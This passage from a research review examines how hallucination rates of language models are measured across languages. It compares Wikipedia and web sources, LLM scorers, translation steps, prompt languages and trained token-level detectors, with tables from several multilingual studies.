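The test of knowledge sources used a smaller sample of 32 people per language, including local and international figures, both well-known and obscure. Local figures came from places such as Spain and South America for Spanish, the Arab world for Arabic, and the Indian region for Bengali. Native speakers checked the same facts against Wikipedia in their own language, English Wikipedia and the whole internet. The researchers treated the internet verdicts as correct.

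| Language | Gemini's facts, one native page | Gemini's facts, whole internet | GPT-4's facts, one native page | GPT-4's facts, whole internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.3 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 97.3 |
| Arabic | 60.9 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 90.5 |
| Bengali | 57.8 | 82.0 | 61.2 | 97.5 |

When facts are checked against a single native-language page, GPT-4 scores 27 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish. When they are checked against the whole internet, that gap disappears, and Gemini's shrinks from 17.5 points to 0.9. More than a third of GPT-4's Bengali facts were true but missing from the Bengali page, so even a better extractor, retriever or scorer could not have confirmed them from that page.

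Arabic doesn't fit this pattern. Even when claims are checked against the whole internet, its score stays 7 points below Spanish for GPT-4 and 14 points below for Gemini. The models may really be less accurate in Arabic, or the Arabic sample may contain people who are harder to write about accurately.

The comparison between sources is strong evidence, because people judged the same facts twice and only the source changed. The comparison between languages is much weaker, because each language has only 32 biographies, about different people, and the scores leave out irrelevant answers. The Bengali biographies are also shorter, and a short biography can include only the best-known facts. So GPT-4 may still be less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish, despite near-identical scores of 97.3 and 97.5, but its low one-page score in Bengali is not evidence of this.

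In the larger sample, GPT-4's one-page score was 72.0 in Bengali, so 61.2 is not typical for that language either. The Spanish score was 82.9, which makes the gap 11 points, compared with 27 in the smaller sample. The choice of people alone can therefore more than double the gap.

For Bengali, English Wikipedia was the better source for every group of people, including local people, although it covered them less well than international ones. For Spanish and Arabic, the native edition was better for well-known local people, while English was better for obscure international ones. Multi-FAct's use of English Wikipedia therefore looks reasonable for Bengali, but it would miss some true facts about famous Spanish or Arab people.

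### Scorers that answer from memory

Vu and colleagues also compared four models as scorers. GPT-4's scores were too high and Gemini's too low in all three languages. The table shows each model's scores for GPT-4's biographies of the 32 people, using one native Wikipedia page.

| Scorer | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 88.4 | 81.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
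| GPT-3.5 | 90.9 | 88.9 | 71.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.4 | 78.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemini | 72.8 | 73.7 | 53.0 |

Using the same biographies and Wikipedia pages, a researcher who used GPT-4 would report no gap between Spanish and Bengali, while one who used Gemini would report a gap of 20 points. The smaller models are also unpredictable. On the larger sample, GPT-3.5 came close to the human score in Bengali and Mistral fell well short of it, the reverse of the Bengali column here.

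In a separate test, Mistral and another open model, BLOOMZ, scored translations of Min's facts in several languages. Because the facts were the same in every language, a perfect scorer would have given each language the same score, but these models' scores varied noticeably. Within each language, both models still ranked the subject models in roughly the right order. Vu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline can compare models in one language but cannot compare languages, which seems right for the scorers they tested.

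GPT-4's high Bengali score is odd, because the page it received lacked evidence for more than a third of the facts. To find out why GPT-4 approved them, the researchers examined 180 cases in which it disagreed with the native speakers:

- In 100 cases, GPT-4 approved a fact that was true but absent from the page. For example, it accepted that a singer's father was a musician, which English Wikipedia confirms and the Arabic page doesn't mention.
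- In 23 cases, it approved a fact that was absent from the page and also false.
- In 9 cases, it misread the evidence. It accepted that Al Capone died of a heart attack, although the Spanish page gives pneumonia.
- The other 48 came from retrieval failures, lost tables, debatable claims and assorted problems.

The paper groups the first three kinds together as 73% of GPT-4's errors. Leaving out the misreadings, 68% of the errors involved facts that were not on the page. GPT-4 was apparently relying on what it had learned in training. True facts missing from the page accounted for 29 of its 60 errors in Spanish and 40 of 60 in Bengali, so this inflated the score more in Bengali, where Wikipedia had less information.

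Gemini's 180 errors were spread more evenly across causes. The model approved a true fact that was missing from the page in 35 cases, overlooked or misread evidence in 33, and never received the right passage in another 33. In 32 cases the evidence was in a table or an infobox (the summary panel beside an article). The pipeline loses both when it converts the page to plain text.

GPT-4 was judging its own biographies, so if it had learned a false date in training, it could write the date as the subject model and then approve it as the scorer. Its habit is therefore not clearly a strength, even though its Bengali score of 91.7 is much closer to the internet score of 97.5 than the native speakers' page-based score of 61.2 is.

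Gemini's biographies are a fairer test of GPT-4's memory. When GPT-4 judged Gemini's Arabic facts without the Wikipedia passages, its agreement with the internet verdicts fell from 85.9% to 75.3%. The passages therefore still helped, even though GPT-4 often went beyond them.

Newer models vary a lot in this respect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that follows instructions should accept candidates that match the wrong answer, but many of the models rejected them. With randomly chosen wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points on three of the four question sets. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points.

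When the replacement reference matched the judge model's own answer, the loss almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions. They departed from the reference when it conflicted with their own answers. Larger models were not reliably better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions fixed the problem.

When a Wikipedia page is thin, the evidence is missing instead of wrong. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle missing evidence in English in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked models to judge a claim and cite the sentences they had used, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that relies only on the text should then answer that there is not enough information, unless the remaining sentences also settle the claim.

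On claims about Wikipedia articles, accuracy against the original labels fell after the first round of deletion to 45% of its starting level for GPT-4o-mini, 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 56% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, because an article may contain the same fact twice. But after four rounds, accuracy was still at 22% of its starting level for GPT-4o-mini and 32% for Llama, compared with under 2% for Gemini.

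Training can largely stop a model from judging claims without evidence. Deng and colleagues showed Llama each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without, and trained it to withhold a verdict when the evidence was missing. It then kept only 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. Ordinary training, on claims that always came with their evidence, made the problem worse, and Llama kept 89% of its accuracy after the same deletion. A team that trains its own scorer could therefore end up with one that is accurate on standard tests but hardly uses the evidence. Neither study tested Bengali or any other low-resource language, where missing evidence would matter most.

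### What translation helps and harms

Shafayat and colleagues translated biographies into English and checked them against English Wikipedia, which changed both the language and the source of the evidence. Vu and colleagues kept the source the same and changed only the language, translating both the facts and the native Wikipedia pages into English with Google Translate.

Translation mostly helped the weaker tools. GPT-3.5 and Mistral became more accurate in Arabic and Bengali, and Gemini did in Bengali. GPT-4 became less accurate on Gemini's biographies in all three languages, perhaps because it already processed the originals well and translation only added errors.

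Much of the benefit of translation came from better retrieval. When Gemini scored its own Bengali biographies without translation, it agreed with the native speakers' page-based verdicts on 71.9% of facts. Translating everything before retrieval raised agreement to 79.5%, while retrieving in Bengali and translating afterwards lowered it slightly, to 70.3%. Neither order helped with GPT-4's Bengali biographies.

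More accurate verdicts on single facts did not always produce a more accurate overall score. When Mistral scored GPT-4's Bengali biographies, translation raised the score from 59.5 to 74.5, further from the native speakers' 61.2. Translating a Bengali page also can't add information that the original lacks, so this kind of translation can't close the gap caused by the source.

### Three remedies

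The researchers then tried three ways of giving the scorer more evidence. They used Gemini as the scorer each time, because it relied less on its own knowledge than GPT-4 did.

The smallest fix gave Gemini 20 passages from the native Wikipedia page instead of 8. Another let Gemini search Google and judge each fact from the results. In the third, GPT-4 turned each fact into a question and wrote a text answering it. Gemini received this text, which nobody had checked for accuracy, along with the Wikipedia passages.

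In the table, the number in brackets is accuracy, the percentage of facts on which Gemini agreed with native speakers who could use the whole internet.

| Biographies by | Evidence | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 passages | 72.8 (74.0) | 73.7 (78.3) | 53.0 (55.1) |
| GPT-4 | 20 passages | 77.3 (78.5) | 76.7 (81.1) | 63.5 (65.7) |
| GPT-4 | Google Search | 90.3 (89.9) | 87.7 (86.3) | 88.0 (87.8) |
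| GPT-4 | Passages and GPT-4's text | 93.5 (91.9) | 82.4 (84.6) | 70.0 (71.1) |
| GPT-4 | Native speakers, whole internet | 97.3 | 90.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini | 8 passages | 63.3 (74.3) | 56.4 (77.9) | 43.8 (60.6) |
| Gemini | 20 passages | 67.0 (77.3) | 60.6 (79.9) | 52.6 (69.1) |
| Gemini | Google Search | 81.5 (83.2) | 72.3 (80.3) | 75.6 (86.8) |
| Gemini | Passages and GPT-4's text | 78.8 (84.6) | 64.4 (83.6) | 59.4 (74.8) |
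| Gemini | Native speakers, whole internet | 82.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

Retrieving more passages helped most in Bengali, where the retriever was weakest. But the average page had only 13 to 16 passages, so retrieving 20 usually covered the whole page and left little to gain from better retrieval. With 20 passages, Gemini scored GPT-4's Bengali biographies at 63.5, close to the native speakers' score of 61.2 using the same page. Almost all of the remaining gap to 97.5 came from the source.

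Web search is the only remedy that nearly removes the gap between Spanish and Bengali, cutting it from 20 points to 2 for GPT-4's biographies. The search results often contain facts that the Wikipedia page leaves out. For example, Google results mentioned that the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak has written books about translation, but the Wikipedia page didn't. Web search also has an advantage in this test because the native speakers who set the standard used the internet too.

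GPT-4's text worked surprisingly well in Spanish, where it gave the highest accuracy for both sets of biographies. It was much less useful in Bengali, and it widened the gap for GPT-4's biographies from 20 points to almost 24 because Spanish gained more. It also brings back the problem of checking GPT-4's claims against its own output. Web search seems the better choice for comparing languages.

The accuracy figures make scorers that approve most facts look better than they are. Since 97.5% of GPT-4's Bengali facts were true, a scorer that approved everything would be 97.5% accurate, better than any of the remedies. Gemini's biographies contain more errors and are a harder test. Approving everything in them would be 82.0% accurate in Bengali, compared with 86.8% for web search. In Spanish, even the most accurate remedy beats approving everything by less than two points, so none of these scorers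 is very good at catching false facts.

Adding evidence can also backfire. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two small open models write about rivers, natural disasters and car models in English and Chinese. They checked the answers against each subject's own Wikipedia page, then against a larger pool that included ten pages from Wikipedia's search. With the larger pool, GPT-5's English scores changed only modestly, but its Chinese scores fell from 0.38 to 0.20 for rivers and from 0.40 to 0.18 for disasters.

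Braslavski and colleagues suspect that their retriever ranks Chinese passages badly. The scorer still received only five paragraphs per fact, so a misleading paragraph from another page could take the place of a useful one. Vu and colleagues had avoided this by using more passages from the same page. Extra pages may therefore help only if the retriever can choose well among them or the scorer can process many more passages at once.

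GPT-5 also scored 17 to 26 points lower in Chinese than in English when the checker used one page. The measurement tools probably explain part of this gap, so measurement is still a problem with newer subject models. When the researchers translated Min's labelled facts and pages into Chinese, their checker scored them at 53.9%, while people had scored the originals at 61.7%. The researchers also used Llama as the scorer for English and Qwen for Chinese.

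### Broader multilingual sources since 2024

Web search results change from day to day, which makes a study hard to repeat. Two newer collections offer fixed alternatives that are broader than a single Wikipedia page.

*MegaWika 2* (Barham, May and Van Durme, 2025) contains 77 million Wikipedia articles in 50 languages. It also includes 172 million web citations from these articles, with the text of the cited page for 63 million of them. A newspaper profile cited in a short Bengali article may contain many details that the article omits, so these texts could fill some of the gaps that Vu and colleagues found. English accounts for about a third of the texts. The collection also drops any cited page with fewer than 100 words separated by spaces, which works badly for Chinese because it is written without spaces between words. Barham and colleagues plan to revisit this rule.

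*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from Wikidata. It links 1.7 billion of Wikidata's statements, such as a person's place of birth, to evidence in 316 editions of Wikipedia. Each of its 3.01 billion pointers leads to an exact sentence, infobox field or table cell. Wikidata's statements aren't tied to any one language, so a pipeline could use a sentence from a Spanish page to support a claim in Bengali. With the pointers to infoboxes and tables, it would also recover the evidence that Gemini lost in 32 of its 180 errors.

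People who checked 4,200 of the pointers found 92.1% correct, with 93.8% correct in the best-resourced group of languages and 88.3% in the group with the least text. Missing evidence is a bigger problem, because the method fails to link an estimated 17% of facts in the best-resourced group and 36% in the group with the least text. A checker that treated claims without a pointer as unsupported would therefore penalise low-resource languages, much as thin Wikipedia pages do. The top five languages have 63.4% of the pointers, and the bottom 200 have 2.7%. FactNet also can't support a claim that is absent from Wikidata, even if it is well known locally.

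Shen and colleagues used the collection to question GPT-4o about single facts. It was wrong 22.4% of the time in English, 35.7% in the middle group of languages and 44.1% in the group with the least text. The answers are in Wikidata, so sparse Wikipedia pages can't explain the difference. However, the questions may not have been equally hard across the groups.

That result is much worse than GPT-4's 97.5% in Bengali, but the tasks are very different. A model writing a biography can include only facts it is likely to get right. A question about someone's date of marriage asks for one specific fact, and GPT-4o declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions.

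## Three scoring setups compared in 19 languages

Vu and colleagues compared sources and scorers in three languages and had native speakers check the results. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) ran a larger comparison without native speakers, using biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. They scored the biographies in three setups, changing first the language of the prompt and then the language of the Wikipedia page.

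English scored highest in all three setups, but its lead varied widely between them, from 17 to 26 points over low-resource languages and from 9 to more than 22 points over medium-resource languages.

### The design

The researchers tested six open models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families: Meta's LLaMA-3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion) and Cohere's Aya-23 (8 and 35 billion). All 485 people have a Wikipedia page in each of the 19 languages. The researchers used three wordings of the request, such as "Tell me a biography of" and "Give me a biography of", and averaged the three scores for each person. Each model therefore wrote over 27,000 biographies for each prompt language.

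They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages:

- English, with 46% of the text, is in a group of its own.
- The high-resource group is Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French and Polish.
- The medium-resource group is Vietnamese, Turkish, Persian, Korean, Arabic, Hungarian, Thai and Hindi.
- The low-resource group is Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese, each with 0.1% or less.

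Mistral-7B, in a newer version than the one in Multi-FAct, split the answers into facts and judged them. GPT-4 did the translating. The three setups look like this for Tamil:

| Setup | Prompt | Text that Mistral checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, English source | English, ending with "in Tamil" | The answer, translated into English | English Wikipedia |
| Native prompt, English source | Tamil | The answer, translated into English | English Wikipedia |
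| Native prompt, native source | Tamil | The answer in Tamil | Tamil Wikipedia |

The model has to write the biography in Tamil in every setup, including the one with the English prompt.

### Scores and gaps

The table gives the average score for all six models, with the number of facts per answer in brackets.

| Language group | English prompt, English source | Native prompt, English source | Native prompt, native source |
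|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 (79) | 71.8 (82) | 70.3 (103) |
| High-resource | 70.2 (68) | 69.3 (73) | 58.5 (65) |
| Medium-resource | 64.7 (54) | 61.3 (59) | 47.8 (49) |
| Low-resource | 56.9 (38) | 47.6 (34) | 44.4 (53) |

Subtracting each group from English gives the language gap in points:

| Language group | English prompt, English source | Native prompt, English source | Native prompt, native source |
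|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 3.5 | 2.5 | 11.8 |
| Medium-resource | 9.0 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| Low-resource | 16.8 | 24.2 | 25.9 |

The gap in the number of supported facts is even larger. With native prompts and the English source, a biography in English has about 59 supported facts, while one in a low-resource language has about 16.

### How much of this is measurement error?

For English, the three setups should give nearly the same score, because the prompt and the source are always in English, but the scores range from 70.3 to 73.7. The first setup's request differs slightly because it adds "in English". The second and third setups score the same answers, but Mistral found 82 facts per answer in one and 103 in the other. The paper doesn't explain this difference, though GPT-4 may have condensed the English answers when asked to "translate" them. A change of two or three points between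 setups is therefore weak evidence about a language.

Chataigner and colleagues also scored English Wikipedia against itself. A perfect pipeline would give 100%, but the scores were typically between 90% and 100%, so the pipeline sometimes rejected statements from the text it was checking against. On Min's human-labelled English biographies, Mistral's scores differed from the human scores by 9 to 11 points.

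If these errors were the same in every language, they would largely cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. The paper reports both checks only for English, so it doesn't show whether they are. Scoring Tamil Wikipedia against itself would be an easy way to measure how many points the pipeline loses in Tamil.

### Changing only the prompt

The first two setups use the same source, scorer, translation step and answer language. Comparing them isolates the effect of the prompt's language, except for the filtering of answers described below.

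Switching from an English prompt to one in the native language lowered the low-resource score by 9.3 points, the medium-resource score by 3.4 and the high-resource score by 0.9. The English score moved by 1.9, so only the low-resource drop is clearly larger. That drop suggests that these models have some trouble with requests in Tamil or Swahili, in addition to their trouble writing in those languages.

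Unfamiliar spellings of names don't seem to be the main cause here, though they may explain much of GPT-4's weakness in Chinese and Korean in Multi-FAct. The high-resource group hardly changed, even though Chinese and Japanese make up two-fifths of it. But these 485 people are so famous that the models had probably seen their names in Chinese and Japanese many times.

The native prompts may also have been less natural than the English ones. The researchers translated a template and then inserted each name, but in Polish, for example, a name after "biography of" needs a different ending. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) compared filled-in templates with sentences translated whole in four Slavic and five other languages, and found that models retrieved more facts when given the whole sentences. Some of the apparent disadvantage of native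 prompts could therefore come from bad grammar.

### Changing the source changes the tools too

The second and third setups score the same answers, so the subject model can't be responsible for any difference between their scores. But the third setup uses a different source, has no translation step, and requires Mistral to work in 18 languages besides English.

Two patterns suggest that the tools caused a good part of the drop in scores. First, scores fell by 10.8 points in the high-resource group, 13.5 in the medium-resource group and only 3.2 in the low-resource group. The low-resource languages should have lost the most if thin native Wikipedia pages were the main cause. Second, Japanese and Chinese did worse than the other high-resource languages only in this setup, although their Wikipedia editions have 1.4 million articles each, not far behind Polish with 1.6 million.

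The researchers noticed one such fault in how Mistral split answers into facts. For most languages, it translated the facts into English without being asked to. The pipeline then compared English facts with a Tamil or Japanese page, so this setup was not really native verification.

Answering in the wrong language is a known weakness of Mistral's models. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) named the problem "language confusion" and found it severe in Mistral and Llama models. It can affect a whole answer, single lines or single words.

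The paper is also slightly unclear about the source, referring to both Wikipedia "summaries" and Wikipedia pages. If Mistral was given only the summary at the top of each page, it would have marked many true details as unsupported.

Chataigner and colleagues consider the native prompt with the English source the most suitable setup because people normally ask questions in their own language. Their choice seems right for this scorer.

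### The gap depends on the model

The averages hide large differences between the six models. This table shows how far each model's low-resource score falls below its English score.

| Subject model | English prompt, English source | Native prompt, English source | Native prompt, native source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 8B | 39.7 | 41.8 | 28.4 |
| Aya 35B | 24.2 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.4 | 35.2 | 27.9 |
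| Qwen 72B | 9.1 | 16.1 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 11.5 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
| LLaMA 70B | 3.4 | −0.7 | 17.3 |

With native prompts and the English source, LLaMA 70B was about as accurate in low-resource languages as in English. Checking the same answers against native pages produced a 17-point gap, which must come from the source and the tools. LLaMA 70B still gave only 48 facts per answer in low-resource languages, compared with 92 in English.

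Aya's large gaps are less surprising because Cohere did not design Aya-23 for any of the five low-resource languages. Lack of official support doesn't fully explain the gaps, though, since Meta doesn't list any of the five for LLaMA-3 either.

The effect of the prompt also comes mostly from two models. With native prompts, Aya 35B dropped 24 points in low-resource languages and Qwen 72B dropped 10. Three of the others dropped about 5, and LLaMA 70B did not drop.

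The models' scores in low-resource languages are closer together with the native source, ranging from 38 to 50, compared with 28 to 67 with the English source. The three weakest models gained points and the three strongest lost them, which would be expected if Mistral's verdicts in these languages were partly guesses. The length penalty may also have contributed, because Mistral found only 19 facts per answer in Aya 8B's translated biographies, compared with 36 in the originals.

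### Answers in the wrong language

Before scoring, the researchers removed answers that a language-identification program classified as being in the wrong language and answers with fewer than 20 distinct words. Between 71% and 95% of answers remained, depending on the model and prompt.

At first only 22% of LLaMA's answers to native prompts passed, because the models kept replying in English. The researchers then named the language in LLaMA's prompts (the French one asked for a biography "en Français"), and the share rose to 88%. The other models' native prompts lacked this instruction, so comparisons with LLaMA are less exact.

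Most Malay and Javanese answers were rejected, so the low-resource averages mainly describe Bengali, Tamil and Swahili. Some Malay answers may have been rejected by mistake, since Malay is easy to confuse with Indonesian. LLaMA also had Japanese answers rejected because it wrote them in Latin letters.

Filtering can change a score without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model scores 70% on 60 well-known people and 30% on 40 others, for an average of 54%. If half of the answers about the lesser-known people are in English and the filter removes them, the average rises to 60%. In four of the six models, more answers failed the filter with English prompts than with native ones, so this effect may have favored English prompts. Scoring only the people who had valid answers in both setups would remove the problem, but the paper doesn't report this.

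Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, measured what such a filter can do. They varied the question language and the requested answer language separately, using six languages and ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In a sample that people checked, only 61.4% of answers were in the requested language.

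On translated trivia questions, asking in English raised accuracy by 21.3 points when the requested answer was in English and by 11.7 points when it was in another language. Keeping only answers in the requested language reduced these gains to 15.2 and 8.1 points. The comparison with answers in another language, where filtering removed almost a third of the gain, is nearly the same as the one between Chataigner's first two setups.

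Counting every wrong-language answer as false would be no better. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before English trivia questions and told the models to ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers. For questions it had previously got right, it gave 148 answers in Hindi script, and 120 of them were still correct. Automatic matching with the English answer key gave an error rate of 71%, which fell to 47% once the researchers accepted those 120. Studies should report the share of wrong-language answers separately, because a correct biography in English and a false one in Tamil are different problems for a Tamil speaker.

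*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that some recent models still don't answer consistently in the language of the prompt. Most also wrote their intermediate reasoning in English whatever the prompt's language, although one version of Qwen3 always reasoned in the language of the question. For models that reason in English, the prompt's language may matter less than it did for Chataigner's models.

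### English prompts help less with local subjects

The 485 people are mostly American citizens or English speakers, as one would expect of people with pages in 19 languages. Using the same people in every language makes the comparison fairer than Vu's, where each language had its own sample. But the models' training data probably contains more about these people in English than in any other language, which favors English prompts.

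Studies with more local subjects often find the opposite. For *ADAM*, Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2025) selected about 1,650 people from every country and wrote multiple-choice questions about them in English and in the main language of their birthplace. Without access to a database, the models did slightly better in the local language. Fame mattered far more than language, with GPT-4 answering about 65% of questions correctly for the least-known people and over 90% for the best-known.

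*CulturALL* (2026) tested questions set in particular cultures and found that accuracy was 8.08% lower with English translations than with the original prompts. Yeom and colleagues also asked about local history, geography, society and celebrities. After they adjusted for the models' overall performance in each language, asking and answering in the local language added 17 points for Korean topics and 19 for Hindi ones.

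A model may even recall a fact better when the question is in a different language from its answer. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), Llama 3 models answered most Chinese and Korean questions in English, yet they did better with the original questions than with English translations.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how a fact's origin affects accuracy. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked through a question in another language before answering in the original one. On facts documented in only one language's Wikipedia, working in English improved accuracy by 9 points over answering directly. Accuracy improved by 15 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language. Working in the question's own language added only 6 points, so extra reasoning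 alone doesn't explain the larger gains.

These results are fairly consistent. English prompts tend to help with facts that are widely documented in English, while prompts in local languages tend to help with facts that are mostly documented locally. Chataigner's sample contains mainly facts widely documented in English, so the 9-point advantage of English prompts over prompts in low-resource languages probably doesn't apply to questions about a Tamil novelist, for example.

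The type of prompt also matters. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changed the language of the general instructions that come before a question, but not the language of the question itself. English instructions did marginally worse than instructions in the same language as the question.

Stronger models may depend less on the language of the question, at least when they are given the evidence. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia pages, an English one without the relevant fact and one in another language that contained it. Three open models with 8 billion parameters found the fact 12 to 18 points more often when the question was in the same language as the page that contained it. Five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5, showed little or no difference. Because the models could read the fact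 in the pages, this doesn't show that those five would recall a biography from memory equally well in every language.

### Small changes in wording

The three wordings of the request mean almost the same thing but produced different scores for the same person. With native prompts and the English source, the standard deviation across wordings was 5.1 points in English, 6.6 in high-resource languages, 8.0 in medium-resource ones and 10.2 in low-resource ones. The other two setups show the same pattern.

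Chataigner and colleagues interpret the wider spread of scores in low-resource languages as lower consistency, but shorter answers would also widen the spread. If each fact independently had the group's average chance of being supported, the standard deviation would be 5.0 points for an English answer with 82 facts and 8.6 for a low-resource answer with 34. Facts in a biography aren't independent, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that answer length accounts for much of the difference.

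This variation has little effect on averages over hundreds of people, but it matters much more to someone who asks once or to a study that covers a few dozen people and uses only one wording.

Other evidence suggests that models really are less stable in low-resource languages. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in math problems, where the length of the answer doesn't affect the score in this way. The median drop in accuracy was almost three times as large in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, as in Chinese. Gemini 3.0 Flash was more stable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may vary less than the ones Chataigner tested.

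## Estimating hallucination rates with trained detectors

A trained detector is a classifier that takes a reference text and an answer, and labels each token of the answer as true or false. The share of tokens labeled false is the hallucination rate. Unlike all the pipelines described so far, a detector does not split the answer into facts before checking it.

This rate is not comparable with a FActScore, because it is a share of words and a FActScore is a share of facts. In the short biography of Satyajit Ray, a perfect detector would mark only "Palme d'Or" and "Mumbai", which are 3 of the 35 words (about 9%). The same errors make two of the eight facts false (25%).

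Detectors take little compute to run and show exactly where in a sentence an error is. But training them requires text with the errors already marked, and few languages have much of it. According to *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Hallucination Detection in German* (2024), most research on token-level detection had been in English because other languages lacked good datasets. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš used machine translation and GPT-4 to make up for the shortage. Their dataset, mFAVA, covers 30 languages. They found no link between a language's resources and its hallucination rate, but their method has a flaw that could hide such a link or create false differences between languages.

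### Training on translated errors

The training data began as an English dataset called FAVA. To build it, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors one at a time into correct passages, with an average of 3.1 errors per Wikipedia passage. The errors are of six types: a wrong name or number, a wrong relation between two things, a sentence that contradicts the evidence, an invented thing, an opinion, and a claim that nobody can verify.

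Islam and colleagues translated about 30,000 of these passages into each of the 30 languages with NLLB, Meta's open translation model, and carried the error marks over. They then trained Llama-3-8B to label the tokens of an answer, given the Wikipedia article it should agree with. A language model normally sees only the words before each token. Letting the detector also use the words that follow improved results in four of the five languages where people had labelled test passages, the exception being Chinese.

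One detector trained on all 30 languages did better than separate detectors for each. On human-labelled Arabic, for example, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 61.6, compared with 54.4 for the Arabic-only detector. It was much worse at naming the type of error, with F1 scores between 30 and 52, so the researchers estimated only the overall hallucination rate.

English is not among the 30 languages, so the study can't measure the gap between English and other languages. The researchers also dropped languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them badly. The remaining low-resource languages are therefore ones that GPT-4 can write, which makes it harder to find a link between hallucination rates and a language's resources.

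### How GPT-4 and human annotators labelled the test passages

Correcting for a detector's mistakes requires its precision, the share of marked tokens that are false, and its recall, the share of false tokens that it marks. To measure both, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 300 questions in each language and then add errors of the six types to its own answers.

In 25 languages, the only labels are GPT-4's record of where it inserted errors. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, paid annotators also marked the passages, without knowing where GPT-4 had inserted errors. They found 5,777 errors in about 1,500 passages, nearly four per passage. They judged about 40% of the errors likely to fool a reader and 47% unlikely to.

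### From marked tokens to a rate

Suppose the detector marks D tokens out of a total of N, with precision P and recall R. The number of marked tokens that are really false is P × D. These are only a fraction R of all the false tokens, so the total number of false tokens is P × D ÷ R. Dividing by N gives the estimated rate:

hallucination rate = (P × D) ÷ (R × N)

Measured against GPT-4's labels, the detector averaged 88% precision and 76% recall. If it marked 8,000 of 100,000 tokens as false, about 7,040 of those would be correctly marked. Since it finds only 76% of false tokens, the true total would be about 9,260, or 9.3% of all tokens.

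Precision and recall affect the estimate only through their ratio, so a poor detector can still give a good estimate if its false alarms and misses balance out. Islam and colleagues rely on this when they say the detector's absolute accuracy is not what matters.

### No link with a language's resources

To get realistic answers, the researchers took 25,685 articles from the Wikipedia editions of the 30 languages and had GPT-4 generate up to two questions about each, 51,133 in total. In a sample they checked by hand in five languages, the article contained the answer to 98% of the questions. Eleven open models then answered the questions without seeing the articles. The models have about 2 to 9 billion parameters, date from 2024, and belong to the Llama 3, Aya-23, EuroLLM, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families.

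Averaged over all languages, the models' hallucination rates ranged from about 7% to 12%. The two Gemma models had the lowest rates, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen had the highest. Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones, although the larger Gemma did slightly worse than the smaller.

Of the 30 languages, Sindhi had the lowest hallucination rate (5.83%) and Hebrew the highest (16.81%). Sindhi's Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Across languages, the rate did not correlate with the size of the language's Wikipedia or its share of Common Crawl. Answer length also had almost no correlation with the rate (−0.05).

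The researchers also found higher hallucination rates in models that officially support more languages. EuroLLM supports 35, while Gemma 2 officially supports only English. The correlation is strong (0.88), but the reported p-value of 0.049 is consistent with only five data points, so a single model family could change the result. The families also differ in training data and methods. The evidence is too weak to conclude that adding languages makes a model less accurate.

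### Why Hebrew comes out so high

Most of the difference between the reported rates for Hebrew and Sindhi comes from the correction for the detector's mistakes. The last row of this table gives the approximate share of tokens that the detector marked, calculated from the reported rate.

| | Hebrew | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Recall | 33.0% | 69.4% |
| Precision ÷ recall | 2.51 | 1.18 |
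| Estimated hallucination rate | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Share of tokens marked | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The detector marked only slightly more of the Hebrew text than of the Sindhi text. The correction multiplied the Hebrew figure by 2.5 because the detector had found only a third of the errors that GPT-4 put into the Hebrew test passages. The correction is right if the detector also misses two-thirds of the errors in real Hebrew answers, but if its recall there is 50% and its precision is unchanged, the Hebrew rate falls to about 11%. No human labels exist for Hebrew or Sindhi to check this.

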